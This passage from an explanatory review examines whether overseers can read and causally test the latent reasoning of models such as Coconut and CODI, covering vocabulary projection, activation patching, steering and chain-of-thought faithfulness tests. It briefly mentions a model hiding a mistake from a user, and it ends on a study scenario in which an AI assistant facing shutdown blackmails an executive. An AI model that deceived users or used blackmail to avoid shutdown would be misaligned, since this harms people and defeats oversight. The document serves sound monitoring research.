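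The arithmetic results make the early-stopping test harder to interpret. Latent thoughts raised accuracy by 5.9 points in one model, but in the other three they made little difference or slightly lowered it. Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues, who devised the three-mode design used here, had found a gain of about five points for CODI on Llama. A model trained only to answer after six latent thoughts does badly without them, but a model also trained to answer immediately may do almost as well without them. So a model can depend on its latent thoughts for a problem it could have learned to solve without them.

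On the logic puzzles, the model could already have given the right answer after reading the question. An overseer who found that answer in the decoded latent thoughts might mistakenly conclude that the model had reached it by reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore looked for reasoning steps only in arithmetic.

### One problem, decoded

They applied vocabulary projection to each latent thought and kept the ten best-matching tokens. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku. She solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus, and the question is how long this took her. The worked solution has three steps:

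$$10 \times 3 = 30, \qquad 5 \times 8 = 40, \qquad 30 + 40 = 70$$

Coconut on GPT-2 small answered 70. The table shows where numbers from the solution appeared among the decoded tokens. The program fed states 0 to 5 back into the model as latent thoughts and ended latent reasoning after state 6.

| Hidden state | Decoded numbers and their rank | Place in the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 (second), 10 (third), 30 (tenth) | operands of the first step, and faintly its result |
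| 1 | 30 (first) | result of the first step |
| 2 | none in the top three | |
| 3 | 5 (second), 8 (third) | operands of the second step |
| 4 | 40 (first) | result of the second step |
| 5 | 30 (second) | operand of the third step |
| 6 | 70 (first) | result of the third step |

These vectors are remarkably readable, given that nobody trained them to be read. But each multiplication is clearest when read from two vectors, one for the operands and one for the result. That may reflect the training, in which two latent thoughts replaced each written step. The states don't follow that schedule, though, since 40 comes first only in state 4, which is in the pair that replaced the third step.

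The overseer also has to infer the operators, because they rarely appear in the decoded tokens across the dataset, although "plus" does rank tenth in state 2. It's easy to guess that 3 and 10 give 30 by multiplication. But if the decoded numbers were 2, 2 and 4, the model could have added or multiplied, and those operations give different results for most other numbers.

### How often the steps are there

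To repeat this on 1,194 problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a program that searches backwards for a known solution. It starts from the answer and looks at earlier positions for the operands of the last step, then for the operands of the steps that produced those. It counts a solution as found only if it locates every step, but it doesn't need to find the operators.

When Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly, the program found the dataset's solution 54% of the time. This rose to 65% when any of several valid solutions was accepted, and to 93% when operands could also come from the question. The other three models reached 65% to 71% under that last condition, but only 8% to 17% when the operands had to appear in the latent thoughts. Their vectors mostly hold intermediate results, so an overseer also needs the question to work out what the model did with them.

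Ten tokens at each of several positions might match many solutions by chance. To check this, the researchers tested five solutions of the same length from other problems, and the program found at least one of them in only 2% to 8% of cases. Such solutions are easy to reject, because the program requires a solution's final number to be among the ten best tokens at the answer position, and a solution to another problem usually ends in a different number. A harder test would use wrong solutions that use the problem's own numbers and still reach the right answer.

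The success rate also falls as solutions get longer. For Coconut on GPT-2, it drops from 99% on two-step problems to 38% on five-step problems, and for CODI on GPT-2, from 85% to 20%. Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute this to the models' limited capacity to maintain long solutions, though a longer solution also has more steps that the search could miss.

The method itself causes some of the misses. In one problem, three people own 36, 46 and 40 crabs. The recorded solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76 before adding 46, while Coconut apparently added all three at once. The program found no 76 and counted a failure, even though Coconut's approach was valid. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore regard their rates as a lower bound.

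When the model's answer was wrong, the program found a correct solution in only 24% to 36% of cases. The method accounts for part of this gap, because the search can succeed only if the correct answer is among the ten best tokens, and it was in only 47% to 56% of these cases. The decoded numbers can still show an overseer where the model went wrong, as a chain of thought would. In one problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, so the starting amount must have been $60. Coconut answered 140. Its latent thoughts decode first as 40 and later as 140, so it seems to have multiplied correctly and then added when it should have subtracted.

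### Testing a step by changing the question

The backward search needs a known solution, which an overseer often won't have. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method, forward chaining, generates candidate steps and then tests them. It takes the highest-ranked whole number in a latent thought as the result of a step, and lists the ways to reach that number by arithmetic from numbers in the question, earlier results, and other numbers decoded from an earlier latent thought.

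In their example, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals given out. One of the latent thoughts in CODI on Llama decodes as 17, which could be 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10. The researchers edited the question, ran the model again and decoded the same position.

| Edit to the question | Prediction from 22 − 5 | Prediction from 5 + 22 − 10 | Decoded number |
|---|---|---|---|
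| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

Only 22 − 5 fits all three. Forward chaining then found 22 + 17 = 39 in a later latent thought and 39 × 10 = 390 at the answer.

On 460 suitable problems, the method recovered a complete solution behind 93% of the correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2 when each step had to pass one of three tests, 84% when it had to pass two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. The 93% is probably too high, since 5 + 22 − 10 also passed one test. But requiring all three passes can reject a correct reading, because the model may miscalculate on the edited question. When Izzy had 6 fewer medals instead of 5, for example, the model answered 400 instead of 380. The rates were up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, and the method recovered much less of the working from the Llama version of Coconut than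 from the GPT-2 version.

These tests are better evidence than a matching number in a single run, because the decoded number has to change as the proposed step predicts. But they change the question and observe the hidden state, so they don't show whether changing the hidden state would change the answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that the model uses the steps they decode. Aswal and colleagues obtained the same kinds of readout from control models, which is another reason for caution.

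Forward chaining also works only on a narrow class of problems. The steps must use a few known operations, the numbers must be distinct and fit into single tokens, and every step must depend on something in the question. Many thoughts an overseer would worry about don't meet these conditions. For example, a model's intention to hide a mistake from a user isn't a number that an edit to the question would predictably change. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also suspect that the latent thoughts are readable partly because both models were trained on worked solutions.

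### Reading one vector on its own

Neither search tests whether a latent thought can be interpreted in isolation, since both combine information from several positions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*. They trained a small transformer to pick CODI's eventual answer from four candidates, given CODI's latent thoughts but not the original problem.

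Given a single latent thought, the reader was right 74% of the time for CODI on GPT-2 and 75% for CODI on Llama. Guessing would give 25%, but a reader given blank vectors still scored 36% and 39%, because some candidates are more plausible than others. Given all the latent thoughts up to the same point, the reader scored 76% and 72%. For this purpose, one vector was about as informative as the whole sequence so far, as expected from the LessWrong argument.

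Detecting whether a given number occurs in the reference solution is closer to reading a step than recovering the answer is. On this task, the transformer was right about 75% of the time from one latent thought, where guessing would give 50%. A linear probe scored 50%, so the information may be present in a form that simple tools can't extract. The transformer needed thousands of labelled problems and a question with a fixed set of possible answers. When Wang and colleagues used Patchscope, which has the model interpret the vector without extra training, it gave the right answer 24.5% of the time.

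The LessWrong author hopes for a more flexible tool, an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. iter.ca describes an attempt to train one on the latent thoughts of CODI on Llama. The oracle's interpretations were "mostly coherent but wrong". When asked what the model was thinking about, it output "72", the final answer to the problem. All the training tasks had involved the final answer, so the oracle had probably learned to predict that answer and had learned little about the steps. The experiment was small and informal, but it shows how hard it is to get training data for such a tool.

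Phrases might describe a latent thought better than the single tokens that vocabulary projection produces, and *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) compares several methods for generating them. Any such method can have gaps, though. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what a hidden state represents from what an oracle can put into words, and reports blind spots for particular concepts.

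### Several paths in one vector

The weakness that the LessWrong author concedes is, for some researchers, the main attraction of latent reasoning. A written step has to commit to one word, while a vector could represent several possible next steps together, which they call superposition. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) sets out how this could solve a puzzle like those in ProsQA. Treat the categories as points in a network, and let $V_i$ be the set of points that one can reach within $i$ steps. In a simplified form of the construction, the latent thought $t_i$ is the average of their embeddings $u_v$:

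$$t_i = \frac{1}{|V_i|} \sum_{v \in V_i} u_v$$

If the embeddings have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular to each other, the inner product of $t_i$ with $u_v$ is about $1/|V_i|$ for a point in the set and about 0 for any other point. With four reachable points, each would score about 0.25. An overseer with a list of the categories could therefore recover the whole set, though each member's score falls as the set grows. In the study's small trained model, reachable points scored higher than distant ones, and the most recently reached points scored highest.

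In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) tested whether models reason this way in practice. Suppose Rex is a dax, every dax is both a wug and a zug, and every wug is a blicket. The model must decide whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. A model that follows one path should represent "wug" and then "blicket", while a model that searches both paths at once should first represent "wug" and "zug" together.

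Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied vocabulary projection to Coconut models that started from a pretrained language model, and found that the final answer dominated from the first latent thought onwards. When they removed the latent thoughts from four such models, accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. Hao and colleagues had seen Coconut's first latent thought spread some probability over several categories and took this as a sign of search, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that the most probable category was the model's final answer.

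Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found signs of superposition only in small models that they trained from scratch. These models gave the most probability to the correct next category and a substantial share to its wrong neighbours. They also depended on their latent thoughts. Without those thoughts, a two-layer model's average accuracy over three training runs fell from 96% to 31%. Deeper, narrower models of the same total size depended on them much less, and a 12-layer model's accuracy fell only from 72% to 70%.

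The difference may come from the training objective rather than from training from scratch. The small models learned to predict the $i$-th point on the path from $i$ latent thoughts, which makes it harder to skip steps and go straight to the answer. Models that first learned to write out the solution and then trained on this objective showed a similar pattern. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) also changed Coconut's training on ProsQA, so that early stages rewarded only the next step and later stages reused earlier data. Adding noise to the resulting model's latent thoughts reduced accuracy from 93.6% to about 4%. So the objective can probably make a model depend on its latent thoughts, although this test doesn't show whether they hold one path or several.

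Soft Thinking is meant to create superposition without training, by feeding a model a weighted mixture of word embeddings instead of a single word. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, processed the mixture almost exactly as it would the most probable word alone. The mixtures were mostly one word to begin with, but even equal mixtures collapsed in the middle layers. When several tokens did have substantial weight, they were often punctuation marks or other tokens that didn't represent different lines of reasoning.

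Some evidence from arithmetic points the other way. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) examined models trained with a different method, Latent-SFT, on problems with several valid solutions, and found evidence for about three or four solution paths on average. But different solutions to one problem often share intermediate results. In the crab problem, both ways of reaching the total use 36 and 46. A vector that encodes 36 could then count as evidence for two paths even if the model follows only one, so the number of paths may overstate how many ideas the vector holds.

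A vector that holds several ideas may still be readable if the model's developers choose how to combine them. *MUX* (2026) trains latent thoughts to match vectors that encode several words or hypotheses in a known way, and reports that probes can recover interpretable content from the latent thoughts. Coconut and CODI don't use a fixed encoding, so an overseer has to guess which ideas a vector might contain before trying to separate them.

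## What have causal tests on latent thoughts shown?

The wording of a problem determines both a latent thought's contents and the model's answer, so the two will be correlated even if the model doesn't use the thought to reach its answer. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the thought while keeping the problem the same. Access to hidden states lets them do this, which is the basis of the testability argument for latent reasoning.

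### How to change a latent thought

In the earlier egg problem, four boxes of 12 eggs with five broken leave 43 whole eggs. If a probe decodes 48 from the model's first latent thought, researchers can test that reading by ablation, activation patching or steering.

*Ablation* removes something to find out whether the model needs it. Researchers can skip the latent thoughts altogether, replace one with its average over many problems, or remove only the part that a probe reads. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of how models represent the language they are writing in, gives a formula for removing a part:

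$$h' = h - \big((h-\mu)^\top d\big)\,d$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $\mu$ is the average hidden state, and $d$ is a direction of length 1. The new state $h'$ has the average value along $d$ and is otherwise unchanged. If $d$ represents the product and the model still answers 43, its answer didn't depend on the product in that vector.

*Activation patching* takes three runs. In the clean run, the model solves the original problem. In the corrupted run, it solves a partner problem with a different answer, such as one with five boxes, where 60 − 5 = 55. In the patched run, it solves the partner problem again, but researchers replace one hidden state with the state from the same place in the clean run. If the answer moves from 55 towards 43, the copied state can influence the answer. Testing every component requires a separate run for each, so researchers sometimes estimate the effects from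 gradients and then confirm the most promising ones with real patches, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

*Steering* adds a chosen direction $d$ to a hidden state, $h' = h + \alpha d$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If $d$ pointed from the model's representation of 48 to its representation of 60, adding the right amount of it should change the answer to 55.

### How to score a patch

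Aswal and colleagues score a patch by how far it returns the model to its clean output. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution $Q$ differs from another, $P$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is 0 when the two are identical and grows as $Q$ gives less probability to the tokens that $P$ favours. The researchers average it over the tokens of the answer, skipping fixed phrases such as "The answer is". For a site $s$, meaning one layer at one position, the indirect effect is

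$$\mathrm{IE}(s) = 1 - \frac{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{patched}}}{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where both divergences are from the clean output. An effect of 1 means full recovery, 0 means none, and a negative effect means that the patch moved the output further away.

As an invented example, suppose the clean run gives 43 a probability of 0.9 and 55 a probability of 0.1, and the corrupted run gives the reverse. The corrupted divergence is $0.9\ln 9 + 0.1\ln\tfrac{1}{9} \approx 1.76$. If the patched run gives 43 a probability of 0.6 and 55 a probability of 0.4, its divergence is about 0.23, and the indirect effect is 1 − 0.23/1.76 ≈ 0.87.

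A high score doesn't guarantee that the patch restored the answer. If the patch had left the model assigning each number a probability of 0.5, the divergence would be about 0.37 and the effect would still be 0.79. The score also doesn't show what the copied state represents.

### Patterns without the supposed cause

Aswal and colleagues first checked whether patterns that others had decoded from latent thoughts were specific to latent reasoning. They trained two controls. The *pause control* follows Coconut's training schedule and has latent positions, but each position receives the same learned vector for every problem instead of the previous hidden state. The *mixed-stage control* keeps Coconut's feedback, but 30% of its training steps sample a stage other than the current one. They also inserted latent positions into models that had never trained with them, including ordinary GPT-2 and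 a version trained to write out its steps.

On the ProsQA logic puzzles, Coconut's feedback is supposed to produce a search that considers several categories and then narrows. The researchers measured the probability of each candidate category after each latent thought. In Coconut, a category on the right path was the most probable in 65% of puzzles after one thought and 93% after four. The figure rose from 65% to 97% in the pause control, which has no feedback, and fell from 91% to 71% in the mixed-stage control, which has feedback. So the narrowing doesn't require feedback, and the training schedule can reverse it.

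The results for arithmetic were similar. CODI on GPT-2 had appeared to use its latent thoughts as a scratchpad, because vocabulary projection found intermediate results at every other position. Aswal and colleagues found these results in 70% to 75% of problems at the first, third, fifth and seventh positions, and in less than 1% at the positions between. But the rate also alternated in the model trained only to write its steps, between 36–52% and 7–12%. Averaged over all positions, the rate was higher for the pause control than for CODI (62% against 42%), although the pause control solved fewer problems.

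With Llama as the base model, CODI's strict alternation disappeared. Standard Coconut had matches at 73% of positions and solved 33% of the problems, while the mixed-stage control had matches at 9% and solved 52%. The base model, with no training on the task, had matches at 31% and solved 8%. The share of steps an overseer can decode is therefore a poor guide to how well these models solve problems.

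These controls are strong evidence against inferring a particular mechanism from a decoded pattern, but they don't show that the pattern is irrelevant to the answer. The pause control also computes at its latent positions, since each one passes through every layer and can use information from the question. An overseer may not care whether feedback produced an intermediate result, as long as the model uses that result. Testing whether the model uses it requires interventions.

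### What happens without the thoughts

Aswal and colleagues then removed the latent thoughts from the trained models. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the thoughts before the arrow and without them after it.

| Model | Puzzles, GPT-2 | Arithmetic, GPT-2 | Arithmetic, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 → 97.8 | 35.7 → 7.7 | 33.2 → 12.1 |
| Mixed-stage control | 96.0 → 91.8 | 30.8 → 39.1 | 51.7 → 49.4 |
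| Pause control | 95.4 → 95.6 | 26.4 → 21.4 | 26.8 → 3.9 |
| CODI | 80.0 → 80.0 | 41.8 → 25.6 | 44.6 → 23.5 |

Coconut doesn't need its latent thoughts to solve the puzzles, which agrees with the early-stopping results in the previous section. On arithmetic, it loses most of its accuracy without them, though some of that loss may occur only because it wasn't trained to answer immediately.

Removing the latent thoughts improved the mixed-stage control on GPT-2 by eight points, to 39.1%. Coconut's training begins with complete written solutions, and this control's training may have kept returning to them throughout. Without latent thoughts, the control may have written out its steps, which would explain why its score is close to the 41.9% of the model trained only on written reasoning. If so, the test measures the effect of switching to written reasoning as well as the effect of losing the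 latent thoughts.

### Patching the question and the thoughts

A model that can do without its latent thoughts may still use them when they are available. Aswal and colleagues tested this with activation patching, using pairs of problems with different answers. On the puzzles, restoring the hidden states at the question's positions reduced Coconut's average divergence from 15.3 to 1.6, or by about 90%, while restoring the latent thoughts had almost no effect.

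The thoughts mattered much more on arithmetic. The table gives average divergences for the GPT-2 models, with the indirect effects calculated from those averages in brackets.

| Model | Corrupted | Question restored | All thoughts restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 10.2 | 4.9 (0.52) | 3.2 (0.69) |
| Mixed-stage control | 7.9 | 3.9 (0.50) | 2.8 (0.64) |
| Pause control | 11.7 | 5.4 (0.54) | 6.7 (0.43) |
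| CODI | 10.5 | 4.2 (0.60) | 5.4 (0.48) |

In Coconut, the thoughts from the original problem largely overrode the question when it pointed to a different answer. According to the study's text, the thoughts also had the most influence in CODI, but in these averages the question had more. Restoring the thoughts had a smaller effect on Llama, about 0.20 for Coconut and 0.29 for CODI.

The effects of single thoughts don't add up to the joint effect. In Coconut on GPT-2, restoring the first, second or third thought alone has an effect of about 0.4, while restoring all six has an effect of 0.69. Either several thoughts carry the same information, or restoring an early thought also changes the later ones, which the model computes from it. An overseer therefore can't treat a large effect at one position as evidence that the model performed a separate step there.

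### Influence in a few directions

To find which part of a latent thought matters, Aswal and colleagues calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to each thought. This gives the direction in which a small change to the vector would affect the loss most. They collected these gradients over many problems and found the smallest set of directions that captured 95% of their total squared size. With those directions as the columns of a matrix $B$, they rescaled that part of the thought by a factor $\alpha$:

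$$h' = h + (\alpha - 1)\,BB^\top h$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 removes the part, and values above 1 amplify it. Scaling an equal number of random directions in the same way provided a comparison.

For Coconut on arithmetic, most of the latent thoughts' effect on accuracy came from about 127 of GPT-2's 768 directions. Removing them cut accuracy from 35.7% to 9.2%, almost as much as removing the thoughts entirely, while removing random directions cut it only to 34.6%. The amount removed can't explain this difference, because the selected directions contained 37% of the vector's length and 127 random directions would contain about 41%. The effect was less concentrated in CODI, where removing an average of 36 directions cut accuracy by 6 points, compared with about 16 points for removing all the thoughts.

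On the puzzles, about 12 directions were enough to capture Coconut's gradients, and removing them changed nothing. Amplifying them a hundredfold changed 34% of the answers, compared with 1% for random directions, even though the random change was larger. Aswal and colleagues conclude that influence is a matter of degree, and that a model's thoughts can be capable of changing its answer even when the model doesn't need them. But tenfold amplification changed only 0.2% of answers, so the hundredfold result shows what an extreme change can do and is little evidence of what these thoughts do in normal use.

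On arithmetic problems, amplifying random directions a hundredfold changed 85% of Coconut's answers and 94% of CODI's. Amplifying the selected directions by the same factor changed 86% of Coconut's answers and 40% of CODI's. Amplification this strong disrupts the model's arithmetic whatever the direction represents.

Locating influence this way could show a monitor where to look, but the gradient doesn't reveal what the directions mean. Simpler signs of influence, such as how much a thought changes from one step to the next, are unreliable. On GPT-2, thoughts with little influence hardly changed between steps. On Llama, Coconut's arithmetic thoughts were also nearly static, but removing them lowered accuracy by 21 points.

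### Changing a stored number

In December 2025, Cywiński and colleagues, who devised the three-mode training design in the previous section, ran a narrower test that comes closer to checking what a latent thought means. They trained the one-billion-parameter Llama with CODI and gave it arithmetic problems made from 20 templates. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 members, and then each member recruits 2 more. The intermediate results are 3 + 5 = 8 and 8 × 2 = 16, and the answer is 8 + 16 = 24.

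Using vocabulary projection, the researchers found the first intermediate result in the third latent vector and the second in the fifth. They then replaced each of these vectors with an average taken from other problems. Accuracy didn't change when those problems had the same intermediate results, but it fell notably when they had different ones. Neither replacement made a difference at the other positions. We would expect this if the third and fifth vectors store the intermediate results and little else that the model needs.

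They then replaced the fifth vector with an average that represented a different second result. If the new vector stood for 20 in the example above, the answer should become 8 + 20 = 28. The model gave the predicted answer much more often than with a random vector in that position, but not very often overall, probably because the question still implied the original answer.

To reduce the question's influence, the researchers averaged the hidden states at its positions over 50 versions with different numbers. The averaged states still indicated the type of problem, but the model almost never answered correctly. Adding back the original latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% when the question was intact. Vectors averaged over other problems with the same intermediate results worked equally well, while vectors from problems with different intermediate results didn't help.

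This supports a reading better than Aswal and colleagues' patches do, because the researchers predicted a particular wrong answer and then produced it. The gap between 20% and 55% shows that these numbers account for only part of what the model normally uses. The evidence covers simple problems with two intermediate results in fixed places, and the model had also learned to write out its steps.

The positions of the stored numbers may not be stable either. In Aswal and colleagues' own version of CODI on Llama, matches with intermediate results were most common at the first, fourth and seventh positions. The two teams used different training data and test problems, so an overseer might have to find the stored numbers again for each model, and perhaps for each type of problem.

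### A more favourable reading

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, tested larger models, with three to eight billion parameters. They conclude, on mixed evidence, that latent vectors are faithful, compressed versions of reasoning steps, and that early ones act as "causal hubs" that researchers can steer.

Removing every latent vector changed only 10.7% of answers. Keeping the first vector and removing the rest changed 8.7%. The paper infers that early vectors are critical because fewer answers changed as more of the sequence was kept. But the tests always kept vectors from the beginning, so keeping more also meant removing fewer, and the same trend would appear if every vector mattered equally. Keeping the first vector prevented only a small share of the changes, which doesn't suggest that it was especially important.

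Chang and colleagues found larger effects from steering. Moving an early vector slightly towards one associated with a correct answer, without changing its length, changed 21.5% of answers. In another test, they took one small step in the direction that the gradient showed would most increase the target answer's probability. This changed 24.1% of answers and raised the target's log-probability by 1.02, multiplying its probability by about 2.8. These results show that the model responds to the vector, but the gradient can find a direction that raises the target's probability for any input that affects the output, whether or not that input represents a reasoning step. They report no comparison with random directions for either test.

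The researchers also transplanted whole sequences of latent vectors from one problem into another. They describe this as transferring a reasoning plan, because 48.3% of cases shifted towards the donor problem's answer. But only 2.5% of answers changed, compared with 95% when they transplanted written reasoning. It is hard to tell whether the model followed a plan without knowing how often an unrelated sequence would cause the same shift.

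Finally, the researchers used their findings to edit latent vectors during normal problem-solving, and accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. These gains would be useful if they held up, but one point on GSM8K's test set of 1,319 arithmetic problems is about 13 answers. For Coconut on Qwen3-8B, the reported test accuracies are identical to those on the validation set used to choose the settings, so they may not independently confirm the gains. An edit can also improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to the theory behind it.

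All three studies found that changing latent thoughts can alter answers, and that the effect depends on the model, the task and the position. The researchers disagree mainly about how much this proves. Aswal and colleagues attribute a pattern to latent reasoning only if it is absent from suitable controls. Cywiński and colleagues claim only that certain vectors store certain numbers, and their swaps test that claim directly. Chang and colleagues make the broadest claim, that latent vectors encode reasoning steps, but most of their interventions would succeed on any vector that has some influence on the answer.

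Model size may explain some of the numerical differences. Removing the thoughts had less effect in Chang and colleagues' larger models than in Aswal and colleagues' arithmetic models, perhaps because larger models are better at answering directly from the question. But the teams also used different measures, with one counting changed answers and the other measuring lost accuracy.

### Where causal tests can mislead

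*Agentic Large Language Models* says that activation patching allows "definitive causal claims". Patching can establish that changing a state changed the output of a particular run, but "definitive" is too strong for claims about how the model normally reasons.

Disabling, or ablating, a circuit can make it look unimportant even when the model normally relies on it, because a backup may produce the answer instead. *Many Are My Names* (2026) gives this as a reason to prefer steering to ablation, since adding a signal can have an effect even when several components carry the same information. The puzzle results are more convincing because two tests agree. Removing Coconut's thoughts didn't matter, and restoring them in a corrupted run didn't help.

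Steering has the opposite weakness, because it can put the model in a state that it would never produce itself. Patching can do the same, for example when a thought about four boxes is inserted into a question about five. In the pause control on Llama, amplifying the selected directions had very little effect on the puzzles until the factor reached 100, when the number of changed answers jumped. Aswal and colleagues suspect that this pushed the model outside its normal range. *Steering the Language Axis* uses random changes of the same size to detect this kind of disruption. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) adds a check against the model's own behaviour. It scales the steering vector to the size of the difference between two natural hidden states, and also copies the natural state itself.

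A failed intervention can be just as misleading. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a study of written reasoning, the researchers first checked whether their steering method could change an answer where it should work. It changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from the main experiment. Without this check, they might have reported that the model didn't use the information they had decoded.

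Averaging across groups of examples can also make steering appear to have an effect when it has none. An early summary in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* seemed to show that steering had raised a model's error rate from about 5% to 30%. The 30% figure came from combining three groups of examples, two with almost no errors and one with an error rate of about 94%. Within each group, the rate stayed the same at every steering strength.

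Even when an intervention works, several explanations may fit the result. If replacing a vector changes the model's answer from 43 to 55, the vector might store the product, the number of boxes, or some combination from which the model later calculates the product. More interventions can rule out some of these explanations, but whether they do depends on how much freedom researchers have in matching the model's states to the terms of an explanation.

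*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows how serious this problem can become. It examines a method in which researchers propose an algorithm the model might be using, then learn a reversible function that converts the model's hidden states into the algorithm's variables. For the egg problem, one variable might be the product. The researchers replace its value with the value from another run, convert the result back into a hidden state, and check whether the model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. The proportion of correct predictions is called the interchange-intervention accuracy.

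They prove that if the conversion can be any reversible function, almost any network will match almost any algorithm. The proof assumes, roughly, that different inputs produce different hidden states and that hidden states can lead to every possible output. The conversion can then identify the input from the hidden state, calculate the product itself, and choose a new hidden state that leads to the predicted answer. The explanation fits because the conversion does the calculation, regardless of what the network does.

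Sutter and colleagues also showed this on language models with random parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna". The method reached 100% accuracy in matching the models to an algorithm that solves this task, even though untrained models can't solve it.

Allowing only linear conversions avoids the trivial result, but such a test will miss information that the model stores nonlinearly. For example, Wang and colleagues' small transformer found numbers in CODI's vectors that a linear probe missed. Someone who turned that transformer into a causal test would have to show that it wasn't doing CODI's arithmetic. Cywiński and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they copied averaged vectors without training a conversion, and CODI's own later computation produced the new answer.

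### What a convincing test would need

For the egg problem, a convincing test would start with a specific claim, such as "the first latent thought stores the product, and the model subtracts the broken eggs from it". The researchers would fix this claim, and any probe or conversion it needs, before looking at the test problems. They would then predict that inserting a thought from a problem whose product is 60 changes the answer to 55, and that inserting one from a differently worded problem whose product is 48 leaves it at 43. To separate the effect of the product from that of the number of boxes, they could take the 60 from a problem with six boxes of 10 and from another with five boxes of 12.

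They would also need comparisons that could prove them wrong. Random changes of the same size should not produce 55, and inserting the thought at an unrelated position should have no effect. If none of the interventions had any effect, they would need to test the method on a state known to matter to see whether it worked. To claim that latent feedback is responsible, they would have to repeat the test on a model without it, such as the pause control. To claim that the model normally uses the thought to get its answer, they would have to measure how much of the model's accuracy the stored product explains and check whether the model can also get the answer from the question without using the thought.

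Cywiński and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this. They predict a specific wrong answer, include swaps that should leave the answer unchanged, and use random vectors for comparison. However, they don't include a model without feedback as a control, and their test problems all follow fixed templates. Aswal and colleagues include that kind of control but don't predict which new answer a change should produce.

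## Do written reasoning models permit the same tests?

The tests in the previous section rely on access to hidden states, but a model that reasons in text has hidden states too. An overseer with full access could patch those states in the same way as Coconut's latent thoughts. The overseer could also read and edit the model's chain of thought, or ignore it if they distrust it. This is the strongest objection to the testability argument.

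However, these are different models, so overseers may not understand them equally well even with the same access to both. Latent reasoning would still have an advantage if its hidden states were easier to interpret, if written text misled overseers who would do better without it, or if removing the text made the computation simpler.

### Editing a chain of thought

The simplest tests change the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran four of these tests on a model with 175 billion parameters. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought per question, averaging four sentences each.

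In a truncation test, researchers stop the chain of thought after a given sentence and have the model answer immediately. On three sets of school science questions, the chain of thought changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it did so more than 60% of the time.

A second test inserts a mistake and lets the model continue. In one problem, 30% of a fictional population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model clearly used the altered number. It calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, so it chose 4.67%.

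The other two tests checked whether the chain helps for reasons unrelated to its content. Replacing it with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy over answering immediately, so extra computing time alone didn't help. Paraphrasing it left accuracy about the same, which suggests the wording didn't carry hidden information that the model was using. Newer models may behave differently, especially if they can do more reasoning without writing it out.

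Truncation can miss the importance of an early sentence. Suppose a model chooses its method in the third sentence of its reasoning and does the decisive calculation in the fortieth. If researchers make the model answer right after the third sentence, it may still get the answer wrong, and the test won't show that the choice of method led to the calculation.

### Testing single sentences

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoid this problem by letting the model finish. They start it just before a sentence $S_i$ and generate 100 continuations, then generate another 100 that keep the sentence. From the first group, they select continuations in which the model wrote a replacement, $T_i$, with a different meaning. The importance of the sentence is how far the two sets of answers diverge:

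$$\mathrm{importance}(S_i) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A)\big)$$

Here $A'$ is the answer after a replacement and $A$ is the answer after the original sentence. The researchers applied this to 20 chains of thought from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten hard mathematics problems. Calculations had looked most important when the model had to answer immediately, but resampling gave more weight to sentences in which the model planned, expressed doubt or went back on an earlier step.

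They also tested the model's internals by blocking all attention to one sentence and measuring how much this changed the model's predictions for each later sentence. The results correlated with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 chains, but the average correlation was only 0.20. One reason is that blocking attention measures only a sentence's direct effect, while resampling also includes effects that pass through later sentences. Still, an overseer of a text reasoner can check a test on the text against a test on the hidden states.

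*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used resampling to test whether a reason that a model writes down affects what it does. In the scenario, an AI assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, the researchers collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations for every sentence.

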